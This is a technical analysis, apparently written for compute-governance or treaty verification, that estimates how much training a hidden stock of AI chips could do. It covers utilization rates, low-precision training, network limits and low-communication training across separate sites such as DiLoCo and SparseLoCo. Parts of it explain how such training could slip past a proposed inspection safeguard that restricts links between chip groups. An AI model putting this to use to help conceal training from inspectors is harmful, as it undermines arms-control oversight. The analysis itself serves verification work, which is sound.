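| Model and chips | Number format | Source's count | 6-FLOP rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2,048 H800s | mostly 8-bit | 39% or 44% | 35% | *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* |
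| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, 1,024 H100s | 8-bit | 37% | 32% | NVIDIA |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, 256 GB200s | 16-bit | 34% | 29% | NVIDIA |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, 256 GB200s | 8-bit | 42% | 36% | NVIDIA |
| Qwen3-235B benchmark, 256 H100s | 16-bit | 32% | 28% | NVIDIA |

All five rows are for mixture-of-experts models. The benchmarks are short tests run by the chips' manufacturer, which tuned the settings for each model and forced the router to give every expert the same number of tokens. Loads would be uneven in a real run, so these figures are closer to a ceiling than to an average. DeepSeek did slightly better on its own H800s in a full-length run, which is a sign of how good its engineers were. BaGuaLu-2 averaged 33% on clusters of 128 to 12,288 chips, which is consistent with the benchmark figures being close to a ceiling.

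A capable team can also get much lower utilization. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters on 6,144 GB300s. Utilization reached 21% of the 16-bit peak at full speed but averaged 18%, because the run took most of an hour to get back to full speed after each restart. The team had moved to Blackwell chips during development, and one of its standard routines gave incorrect results on them for its model design, so it changed the design. Another routine interfered with communication between chips, and replacing it shortened each training step by 10%.

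Utilization fell further when Reflection AI trained the model on longer passages, to 14% at 32,000 tokens and 8% at 512,000. Part of that drop occurs because the 6-FLOP rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which increase as passages get longer. Most of a training run uses short passages, so the higher figures matter more for an estimate.

Recent figures for dense models are scarcer. Hu's 8-billion-parameter model ran at about 44% in ordinary 16-bit training, but it was a small model. The best-known figure for Google's TPUs, also for a dense model, is the 46% that Google reported in 2022 for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. Huawei reported 30% in 2025 for Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that it trained on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. A team without Huawei's engineers would probably have done worse.

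Most published utilization figures come from teams with a result to show. Pedersen and colleagues provide rare data on ordinary work, covering 608 training jobs that an Nvidia research group ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025. Utilization averaged 25% across all jobs and 20% across the 52 that used more than 1,500 chips. Pedersen and colleagues describe 35% to 50% as healthy, so typical jobs fell well short even inside Nvidia.

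Analysts often assume 40%, as Dean does in forecasting the compute of leading AI companies, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets a target of more than 40% for training. Assuming 40% is reasonable for a well-tuned dense model. For a mixture-of-experts model and the 6-FLOP rule, it is a little higher than the rate in the best documented large run.

Mixture-of-experts models tend to have lower utilization than dense ones, but they also tend to learn more per operation, so they can still make better use of the chips. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares several mixture-of-experts models and finds that one with fewer active parameters led for much of training when measured by FLOP, but that the comparison changed when each model's FLOP was divided by its utilization. An analyst should therefore not pair the utilization of a dense model with the learning efficiency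 of a mixture of experts, because there may be no single run that achieves both.

### What 8-bit and 4-bit training really gain

Halving the number of bits used to store each number doubles a chip's peak speed but speeds up only part of the work. Suppose multiplications take half of each training step. If they run twice as fast, the step takes 75% as long as before, so training speeds up by a third. Converting numbers to the shorter format also takes time, which reduces the gain further.

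In NVIDIA's benchmarks on 256 GB200s, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic raised the speed from 857 to 1,048 trillion useful operations per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3, and from 750 to 919 for Qwen3-235B. Both are gains of about 22%, although the peak speed doubled.

Training in 8-bit arithmetic appears to reduce a model's quality only slightly. DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. Their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the loss in 16-bit training. Otherwise identical runs with different random starting points can differ by that much. An analyst should therefore assume that a skilled team will use 8-bit arithmetic on any chip that supports it well. The 35% figure for DeepSeek-V3 already includes any speed gained from 8-bit arithmetic.

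Four-bit training is newer, and results differ more. It makes no difference to a stock of H100s, which lack the format. On Blackwell chips, the measured gains over 16-bit training are far smaller than the difference in peak speed:

- *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports about 20% for a model with 4 billion parameters.
- *Quartet II* found gains of 48% for a model with 3.3 billion parameters, rising to 68% for one with 11 billion. Multiplications take up more of the time in larger models.
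- Hu got 47% with Nvidia's standard software and about 100% with custom code.
- Pedersen and colleagues followed a large mixture-of-experts run on 6,144 GB200s that normally combined 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic. When its operators switched to 16-bit arithmetic alone to look for faults, the speed stayed about the same.

The last result is the most relevant to a hidden project because it is the only one at a comparable scale. The large gains come from small dense models, in which multiplications take most of the time.

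Four-bit training also reduces model quality more than 8-bit training does. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compared the two by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The 4-bit version's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher near the end, though scores on practical tasks hardly differed. Hu's 4-bit models finished with losses 0.9% to 2.1% higher than with 16-bit training, and the fastest versions were not the most accurate.

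The gap seems to shrink in larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) puts it below 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and below 0.6% for one with 8 billion. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports the largest test, on a model with 55 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, or 6.6e24 FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule. NVIDIA branched off short 16-bit runs at three points to see how much the loss would improve, and the gap averaged less than 0.4%. The main run kept the last 15% of the network and several sensitive parts in higher precision, which gives up some of the speed gain.

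Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so closing a 1% gap through longer training can take far more than 1% extra compute. Part of the added speed therefore only makes up for the lost accuracy. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) also found that short tests catch methods that fail outright but cannot show which ones will stay accurate over a long run, so there is some risk of wasting a run. A project with one chance to train a large model might decide that 8-bit arithmetic is good enough.

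### Values to use

The recommended values below are judgments based on this evidence. They are shares of the 16-bit peak under the 6-FLOP rule, and they include the gains from 8-bit arithmetic. The last column shows the result for a stock with the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, running for a year at 90% availability.

| Team and chips | Low | Central | High | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled team, familiar chips | 25% | 35% | 50% | 7e25 to 1.4e26 |
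| Skilled team, mixed or unfamiliar chips | 15% | 25% | 35% | 4e25 to 1e26 |
| Inexperienced team | 10% | 20% | 30% | 3e25 to 8e25 |

For a skilled team on chips it knows, the central value is the utilization DeepSeek achieved on the H800. The high value is the top of the range that Pedersen and colleagues call healthy, and a team would probably need a dense model and 8-bit arithmetic to reach it. The low value is the average for Nvidia's research jobs, since a competent team with one important run and months to tune it should do at least that well. If the stock consists mostly of Blackwell chips, 4-bit training could raise the high value to about 60%, but nobody has shown such a gain in a large run.

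A skilled team using unfamiliar chips faces the kind of trouble that held Reflection AI to 18% utilization, so the low value is set slightly below that. Huawei reached 30% on its own chips, which suggests that 35% would be a very good result for anyone else using them.

Mixing chip models lowers utilization in another way. In ordinary training, every chip must finish its share of a batch before the model can update. The earlier stock of 4,000 A100s, 5,000 H100s and 1,000 B200s has a combined peak of 8.44e18 FLOP/s. If each chip gets the same amount of work, the faster ones wait for the A100s, and the stock performs like 10,000 A100s. That is 37% of its peak, so a team that would otherwise reach 35% utilization gets 13%.

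The team would do better without the A100s. The other 6,000 chips would then perform like 6,000 H100s, which is 70% of the whole stock's peak, and utilization would be 25%. Giving faster chips more work would recover some of the rest, but the team would have to write and tune software to do this. An analyst who has already removed the A100s from the chip count should not also lower the utilization to account for them.

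An inexperienced team can start from the training code and benchmark settings that Nvidia publishes for free, which is why the high value is as much as 30%. But such a team lacks practice in noticing problems. On one Nvidia job with 256 H100s, someone had left a debugging option switched on, and utilization rose by a factor of 2.5 when the researchers removed it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning a job to randomly chosen machines in a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower. The central value of 20% matches Nvidia's larger research jobs, and the low value assumes that one mistake of this size goes unnoticed for most of the run.

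For the example stock, every value in the table passes the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, but only some rows include totals that pass California's 1e26. Utilization affects only when the stock would cross the treaty draft's limit of 1e24. The 10,000 H100s would cross it in less than three days at 50% and in about thirteen days at 10%.

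## Limits set by the links between chips at one site

The best utilization figures come from clusters with fast networks. A hidden stock may have a slower network, and its chips would then spend more time waiting for data from each other.

Training a large model takes many chips because a single chip has too little memory and is too slow. Training requires roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient (how far and in which direction to change it) and running averages. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 terabytes, the combined memory of twenty H100s. Even with enough memory, one H100 at 35% utilization would take more than a century to train this model on two trillion tokens.

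### Four ways to divide the work

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to divide the work, which large runs usually combine.

In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes different text. At the end of each training step, the copies add up their gradients so that they all make the same update to their parameters. Each chip receives about two numbers for every parameter it holds, one during the summing and one when the total comes back. This exchange happens once per step, so the network between servers is usually fast enough.

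Tensor parallelism divides the work within layers. Each chip holds part of a layer's parameters and computes part of its output, and the chips must combine their partial outputs after every one or two matrix multiplications. Developers keep this heavy traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips in the same server or rack.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips several consecutive layers. A group sends its output for each token to the next group, and in the backward pass the errors travel back through the groups in reverse order. The traffic between groups is small enough for the links between servers, but chips sit idle at the start and end of each step. With *p* groups of layers and the text of each step cut into *m* portions, the simplest schedule wastes (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time, or 22% for 8 groups and 25 portions. Better schedules fill most of the gaps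 with gradient calculations that no other chip needs right away.

Expert parallelism, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, places the experts on different chips. In every layer with experts, each token's data travels to its chosen experts and back, during both the forward and backward passes. This works best over NVLink, but a large model's experts often fill several servers, so much of the traffic crosses the slower network between them.

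The developers of Falcon-180B, a dense model, combined the first three methods on 4,096 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, they trained 64 copies of the model, each with its layers divided into 8 groups and every layer split across 8 chips.

### How fast the links are

The table gives speeds per chip in one direction. Nvidia advertises NVLink speeds for both directions together, which are twice as high.

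| Chip | Chips joined by NVLink | NVLink (GB/s) | Network between servers (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 300 | 25 |
| H800 | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| H100 | 8 | 450 | 50 |
| B300 | 8 or 72 | 900 | 100 |
| Rubin | 8 or 72 | 1,500 | 200 |

The NVLink speeds for the H100 and B300 come from Nvidia, and the B300's network speed comes from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had cut Rubin's advertised NVLink speed from 3,600 to 3,000 GB/s, but many sources still give a higher figure.

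### Exchanging the gradients of a 100-billion-parameter model

Suppose 10,000 H100s train a dense model with 100 billion parameters in 16-bit arithmetic. Each copy of the model occupies 64 chips, so there are about 156 copies, which together process 16 million tokens per step.

- The computation for one step is 6 × 1e11 × 1.6e7 = 9.6e18 FLOP, which takes 2.8 seconds at 35% utilization.
- Each chip holds 1.56 billion parameters and receives two 2-byte numbers for each, or 6.25 GB.
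- On a fast network, at 50 GB/s per chip, the exchange takes about 0.13 seconds.
- On a slow network, where eight chips share one 100-gigabit network card, each chip gets 1.56 GB/s and the exchange takes 4 seconds.

Chips can do much of this exchange while they compute. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so the gradients for that layer can travel while the chips work on earlier ones. On the fast network, this overlap hides nearly all of the exchange time. On the slow one, a step takes at least 4 seconds even with full overlap, and utilization falls from 35% to 24%. With no overlap, it falls to 14%.

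The chips exchange the same amount of gradient data at each step regardless of how much text they process. With only 4 million tokens per step, the computation would take 0.7 seconds, but exchanging gradients would still take 4 seconds, and utilization would be 6% at best. A project with a slow network would therefore process as much text per step as it could.

Traffic within layers is harder to overlap with computation because the next multiplication depends on the result. If the model has 55 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, and each copy uses the same layout as Falcon-180B, every chip receives about 120 GB of this traffic per step, nearly twenty times the gradient traffic. Receiving it takes 0.3 seconds over NVLink but would take 2.4 seconds over the network between servers, nearly doubling the length of the step.

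### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

A gradient calculated from a sample of text is only an estimate of the best direction for changing the model. More text makes the estimate more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from McCandlish and colleagues (2018):

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The batch size is the number of tokens per step, and the noise scale depends on how good the model already is. When the two are equal, a step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises that share to two thirds, so twice the computation achieves only a third more. Beyond this point, a project can use more chips by enlarging the batch, but much of their work is wasted.

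The usable batch size grows as models improve, though researchers disagree about how fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified calculation assumes a batch of 4 million tokens. The speeds in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* imply about 63 million tokens per step, so the limit may be looser than that calculation suggests.

Delay sets a second limit because training steps must run one after another, as must the layers within each step. Even with unlimited chips, a matrix multiplication and the exchange of data that follows it take about 9 microseconds. For a model with 120 layers, Epoch AI counts 480 of these pairs per step, for a total of 4.3 milliseconds. At 4 million tokens per step, the largest training run that could finish in three months would use about 2e31 FLOP. The steps in the example above last more than 600 times as long as the 4.3-millisecond minimum, so delay hardly matters for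 a stock of 10,000 chips.

### Where efficient training ends

As training runs get larger, moving data makes them inefficient long before delay makes them impossible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled this by searching for the best way to divide a run among a given number of chips. They counted a run as efficient if utilization stayed above 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Three-month runs on H100s stopped being efficient at about 2e28 FLOP for dense models and 7e28 for mixture-of-experts models. The limit for dense models was slightly higher on A100s, at 3e28, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic speed more than on its links and memory.

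Newer hardware has probably raised the limit, mainly because NVLink can now join 72 chips instead of 8. Network speed has roughly kept pace with 16-bit arithmetic, since Rubin is about four times as fast as the H100 in both. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s all joined at NVLink speed, the limit for dense models rose to 4e29. The limit for racks of 72 should fall between 2e28 and that figure. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would gain less, because Rubin's 8-bit speed is nearly nine times the H100's.

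These limits are unlikely to constrain a hidden stock of 10,000 to 1 million H100e at one site. At 35% utilization and 90% availability, 10,000 H100s perform 2.5e25 FLOP in three months, about 1/800 of the limit. A million perform 2.5e27, an eighth of the limit. A longer run leaves more room, because the limit in the simplified calculation rises with the square of the run length, while the computation rises only in proportion to it. Over a year, a million H100s would perform about 1e28 FLOP against a limit of about 3e29.

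The model is optimistic, since it ignores chip failures and assumes that every expert gets an equal share of the tokens. If the true limit were ten times lower, a three-month run on a million H100s would just exceed it, but a run on 100,000 would still be well below it. Training a small model on an unusually large amount of text would also reach the limit sooner, because it takes more steps.

### What slows down a stock gathered piecemeal

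For stocks of this size, the equipment around the chips matters more than these limits. A low-cost network can still be fast. DeepSeek connected its H800s through eight separate networks, a design that could join up to 16,384 chips. It costs about $4,400 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a common three-layer design. In tests on 2,048 chips, training was as fast with this design as with a single network. Ethernet costs less than InfiniBand, the specialized network that DeepSeek used, but its default routing can crowd traffic onto a few links while others sit idle. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* recommends routing that adapts to congestion.

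Networking accounts for about 19% of the cost of a large training cluster, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), so cost alone is unlikely to force a state to use a slow network. An inspector who finds purchase records should check how many network cards each server has and how fast they are. An estimate can use the usual utilization values for H100s if each server has eight 400-gigabit cards, but it should use much lower values if each has a single 100-gigabit card.

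Mixing chip generations does less harm to communication than to computation. An exchange that includes every chip runs at the speed of the slowest link. If some of the chips in the example were A100s with half the network speed, exchanging gradients would take 0.25 seconds instead of 0.13, but the chips could still do this while computing, so it would add no time. The A100s' slower arithmetic would slow training far more.

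Chips with little memory need more communication, because each copy of the model has to spread over more of them. A 40 GB A100 has half the memory of an 80 GB H100. Recalculating intermediate results would save memory but lower utilization.

NVLink connects plug-in H100 cards at most in pairs, so the rest of the traffic has to use the server's ordinary internal connections, at about 64 GB/s in each direction. In the example, the traffic within layers would take about 1.9 seconds per step instead of 0.3. A team with such cards would do better to divide the model by groups of layers.

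### The H800 and the H20

The H800's main handicap is its NVLink speed, which Nvidia cut from the H100's 900 GB/s to 400, counting both directions. DeepSeek worked around the slower links in several ways when it trained DeepSeek-V3:

- It avoided splitting layers across chips, which depends most on NVLink. Instead it divided the model into 16 groups of layers and spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. To make the model fit, DeepSeek recalculated some intermediate results and stored others in 8-bit form.
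- It gave every chip its own 400-gigabit network card, so the network between servers could carry more of the traffic.
- It changed how the model chooses experts. Each token uses eight experts besides one that all tokens share, and these could be on eight different servers, but DeepSeek limited the choice to four. A token's data crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips. This halves the network traffic in the worst case.
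- It sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit form, which halved that part of the traffic again.
- It fed text into the pipeline from both ends, which helped it hide communication behind computation.

Since the run's utilization slightly exceeded that of NVIDIA's H100 benchmark, a skilled team can get about as much training from an H800 as from an H100. The slower links mainly meant that DeepSeek spent more time on engineering and had somewhat less freedom in designing the model. A team without this expertise could still split layers across the eight chips in a server. In the dense example, this would add about 0.3 seconds, or a tenth, to a step of roughly three seconds.

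The H20 keeps the H100's full NVLink speed but counts as only 0.15 H100e, so matching 10,000 H100s takes about 67,000 H20s. Such a stock can still train a large model. IFP cites Tencent's reports as evidence that the company may have used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large. The conversion to H100e already accounts for the H20's main weakness, its lower computing speed. An analyst should not deduct more for slow links, because each H20 has nearly seven times as much link speed per operation as an H100.

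## How one model can be trained across separate sites

The hidden chips may be spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, which is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. How well such groups can train a model together depends mainly on how much data they have to exchange.

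Suppose the 10,000 H100s are split evenly between two sites and train the 100-billion-parameter model from the previous section. In ordinary data parallelism, the sites have to combine their gradients after every step. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the gradients is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) would need about 27 minutes to send that much, while the computation for a step takes 2.8 seconds, so the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time. To send the gradients in 2.8 seconds, the connection would have to carry about 570 Gbit/s.

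A project can either build a much faster connection or send much less data.

### Sites joined by fiber

Large companies can afford the faster connection. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes how a company could spread one 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would use the spare capacity of an existing gas power plant, and 4,800 km of new optical fiber would connect the sites. The run would take 5e28 FLOP, about 500 times what the 10,000 H100s perform in a year.

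The plan uses ordinary data parallelism, in which the sites exchange gradients after every step. Each step processes 1.1 billion tokens and lasts about 5 seconds, and Epoch AI wanted the exchange to take no more than 5% of that, or 250 milliseconds. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the gradients of a 72-trillion-parameter model takes most of the remaining time, even at 6 million Gbit/s between neighboring sites, which is thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. At worst, a 100-day run would take five days longer. The plan depends on the very large batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from published research. Smaller batches would shorten the steps and require faster links.

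A hidden stock of 10,000 chips needs far less. By Epoch AI's figures, one pair of fibers can carry about 51,000 Gbit/s in each direction. That would move the 200 GB in 0.03 seconds, or about 1% of a step. If an inspector learns that two sites share dedicated fiber of this kind, the two can count as a single site in an estimate.

Several companies already train models across buildings or campuses. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI, and in a May 2025 test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, although the developers have not published the distances. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, describes a group of Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, that Google was upgrading with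 high-bandwidth fiber. Three of the sites are about 15 miles apart, and another is about 50 miles away. Microsoft wants to link its data centers in different regions for training. It has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

### DiLoCo, step by step

Sites with ordinary connections have to send less data. The usual approach is based on local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of training). Each participant takes several training steps alone, then they all average their parameters. McMahan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 for training on mobile phones without collecting the owners' data.

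Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model, whose parameters are θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for *H* local steps. It uses AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Site *i* ends up with parameters θᵢ.
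3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved, θ − θᵢ, and sends this change to the others. The average of the changes is Δ.
4. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, applies the average to the shared parameters.
5. All sites replace their copies with the result and begin the next round.

The outer optimizer uses a rule called Nesterov momentum. It keeps a running total *m* of past changes and updates it and the parameters in turn:

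**m ← βm + Δ**

**θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)**

Douillard and colleagues set α to 0.7 and β to 0.9. Suppose that a parameter starts at 1.00 and that two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96, an average change of 0.07. In the first round *m* is also 0.07, so the new value is 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.07 + 0.063), or about 0.907. This is further from the starting value than the sites' average of 0.93. If the average change stayed at 0.07, the outer step would grow over many rounds towards 0.49, which is seven times the average change.

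Two special cases show how DiLoCo relates to older methods. With α = 1 and β = 0, the outer optimizer averages the parameters, as in local SGD. DiLoCo becomes ordinary data parallelism when it takes a single local step and uses plain SGD as both the inner and outer optimizer.

DiLoCo's copies start each round from the same parameters and train separately for only a few hundred steps, which helps explain why averaging them works. Networks trained from different random starting points usually store what they have learned in different places, so the average of their parameters is useless. But research on "linear mode connectivity" has shown that when two networks share a training history, often every model on the straight line between their parameters predicts well, including the midpoint, which is their average.

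Google researchers later found that the changes from different sites have little in common and are almost at right angles to one another. Averaging eight such changes produces a change only about 35% as long as each of them, because the parts specific to each site's text largely cancel out. The part that the sites share is small but recurs in every round, and momentum lets it build up. This probably explains why the outer optimizer matters so much. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) found that removing the momentum raised the loss of their 512-million-parameter model from 2.76 to 2.87.

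With *H* = 500, the number of local steps in most of the 2023 experiments, the sites exchange data 500 times less often than in ordinary training. But each exchange is as large as before, and the chips sit idle until it finishes. In the two-site example, 500 steps take 23 minutes and the exchange takes another 27 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, so the chips would still be idle more than half the time.

### What later versions changed

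*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes. First, the sites exchange the model in fragments of about three layers, in turn on a fixed schedule. Each fragment still gets its full number of local steps between exchanges, but the traffic is spread over time instead of sent in occasional large bursts. Second, the sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined update arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with the progress it has made in the meantime. Third, the sites send each number in the update with 4 bits, which encode a sign and a power of two.

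For a model with a billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens of text, the researchers calculated that ordinary training over a 1 Gbit/s connection would take 1,097 hours. Streaming DiLoCo would take under nine hours, compared with just under seven on an infinitely fast connection. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, Streaming DiLoCo kept the chips computing 95% of the time with a connection of 1 to 5 Gbit/s, while ordinary data parallelism needed about 300 Gbit/s. The required speed hardly rose with model size, because each training step takes longer in a larger model, which leaves more time to send data.

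Sarfi and colleagues compressed the updates much further with a method called SparseLoCo. Each site divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the largest few in each block, in 2-bit form. It keeps everything else and adds it to the next update. With *e* for what a site has kept, each exchange has three steps:

- Add the new change to the remainder: e ← βe + Δᵢ.
- Send a rounded version of the largest entries of e.
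- Subtract what was sent from e.

A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction accumulates until it is large enough to send. This accumulation works much like momentum, so SparseLoCo drops DiLoCo's outer momentum. Using both made the models much worse.

For the 512-million-parameter model, sending about 3% of the entries reduced each message from 1.02 GB to 17.2 MB, a factor of 59. Sending 0.8% reduced it to 5.5 MB, a factor of 187. In the 17.2 MB message, the values take up about 4 MB, and nearly all the rest identifies which entries they belong to.

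These versions still make every site exchange at the same step, so the slowest site holds up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Each site sends its fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program can go ahead once it has received fragments from a minimum number of sites. In most of the experiments the minimum was one, but the program used any spare time to wait briefly for more. It gives each site a weight equal to the square of the tokens it has processed divided by the steps it took, so a site that takes the same number of steps with half as much text per step counts a quarter as much. The program also averages the lengths and directions of the changes separately, so that the combined update doesn't shrink as the number of sites grows.

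In a stock of mixed chips, the faster ones normally have to wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this by letting each site run at its own pace, provided each site has only one kind of chip. When Google tested it with two generations of its own chips, they were busy 100% of the time, compared with 84% when the sites had to wait for each other. But the slowest group, running at its own pace, was only 18% slower than the fastest, whereas an A100 has a third of an H100's speed. Nobody has shown that the method works equally well with a gap that large.

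Google has also tested the system over real distances. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have been. The technical paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning to train conventionally would have reserved more bandwidth. The test still shows that the exchanges fit entirely within the computing time. Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, describes the work as research into using idle chips across Google's data centers.

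Other researchers don't require the sites to agree on an exact average of their parameters after each round. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, the sites mix their parameters approximately, so a slow or broken connection disrupts training less.

### The calculation again

The table uses the earlier example of two sites with a 1 Gbit/s connection. One hundred local steps take 280 seconds. The last two columns give the share of time the chips spend computing, first if they wait for each exchange to finish and then if they keep training during it.

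| Method | Data per exchange | Time to send | Computing, with waiting | Computing, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 200 GB | 27 minutes | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Exchange every 100 steps | 200 GB | 27 minutes | 15% | 18% |
| Every 100 steps, 4-bit updates | 50 GB | 6.7 minutes | 41% | 70% |
| Every 100 steps, 100-fold compression | 2 GB | 16 seconds | 95% | 100% |

One hundred local steps and 100-fold compression together reduce the traffic by a factor of 10,000. If the transfer can take the full 280 seconds, a connection of 57 megabits per second is enough. Epoch AI puts the typical upload speed of a home internet connection at about 60 megabits per second.

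The compression factor is the least certain part of this calculation. It lies between the two factors that Sarfi and colleagues measured, but their model was 200 times smaller. Achieving it also requires a method that keeps the unsent part of each update, or an equally careful alternative. When Google's team simply rounded the updates in Decoupled DiLoCo to 4 bits, the loss rose by 0.09%, but at 2 bits it rose by 32%.

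Adding sites increases the traffic at each one. When sites add up full updates by passing them around a ring, each site sends the equivalent of one full update if there are two sites and 1.75 if there are eight. SparseLoCo's messages are harder to combine because each site selects different entries, so each of eight sites would have to receive the other seven sites' messages. These total 14 GB and take 112 seconds to receive, which still fits within the 280 seconds.

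The speed of an ordinary connection therefore places almost no limit on a project with a few large sites. The model is somewhat worse than one trained at a single site, but the chips lose little time. The same arithmetic applies to a safeguard that Scher and Thiergart propose for declared chips. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128 and restrict the connections between groups, so that the chips could still run models for users but the groups could not exchange gradients. A restriction based on the gradient traffic of ordinary training would be thousands of times too loose to prevent training of the kind described here.

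### Why distance matters little

Bandwidth is the amount of data that arrives each second. Delay is the time before the first data arrives, and no amount of money can reduce it below the time light takes to travel between the sites. In fiber, light takes 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km, or a tenth of a second to reach a site on the other side of the world.

Delay rules out splitting individual layers between distant sites. A multiplication and its data exchange can take 9 microseconds at a single site, and a signal takes more than 500 times as long to cross 1,000 km. Delay matters much less in low-communication training, because the sites exchange data only once in hundreds of seconds. Even if eight sites passed their updates around a ring in 14 stages, with each stage sending data halfway around the world, the delays would add up to 1.4 seconds in every 280 seconds.

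Sites can avoid even this delay by continuing to train while updates are being sent. Douillard and colleagues found in 2025 that the loss rose by less than 0.2% when updates arrived ten steps late, which would be 28 seconds in the example. They recommend a delay of at most five steps, mainly because longer delays brought little further gain in speed. In the 2023 experiments, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.1% when each site's update had a 50% chance of getting lost. Kryś and colleagues report that volunteers on several continents trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, exchanging updates once every 38 minutes.

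### Every site needs room for the whole model

DiLoCo and its successors divide the training text among the sites, but every site holds the entire model. The smallest site therefore limits the size of the model, however many chips the project has in total.

At 16 bytes per parameter, an 80 GB H100 can hold 5 billion parameters, not counting the intermediate results of the computation. A site with 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows in an undeclared cluster, could hold at most 80 billion parameters. The trillion-parameter model that 10,000 H100s could train in a year needs 16 terabytes of memory at every site, which takes at least 200 H100s. Two sites of 5,000 chips could each easily hold that model, but a hundred sites of 100 chips would have to train a smaller one.

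Mixture-of-experts models reach this limit sooner, because a site has to store the inactive parameters too. DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would fit on eight H100s, but all 671 billion would need about 135 H100s. A project can use fewer chips by storing some values in shorter formats or in the servers' ordinary memory, though this usually slows training somewhat.

DiLoCo needs extra memory because each site also stores the shared parameters from the last exchange and the outer momentum. Unless something is done to limit this, it increases the memory needed for the parameters and AdamW's running averages by two thirds compared with ordinary training. Streaming DiLoCo needs the extra values for only one fragment at a time and can keep the rest in ordinary memory instead of on the chips. For a 100-billion-parameter model, it then adds about 20 GB, or 2%, to the memory needed on the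 chips.

A project with many small sites could try to split the model's layers among them, as in pipeline parallelism, but the sites would again have to exchange large amounts of data at every step. In the 100-billion-parameter example, the forward pass sends 12,288 numbers per token, or about 25 kilobytes, across each boundary between sites, and the backward pass returns the same amount. With 16 million tokens per step, that is about 390 GB in each direction, nearly twice the size of the gradients. Taking more local steps doesn't help, because no site can complete a step without the others.

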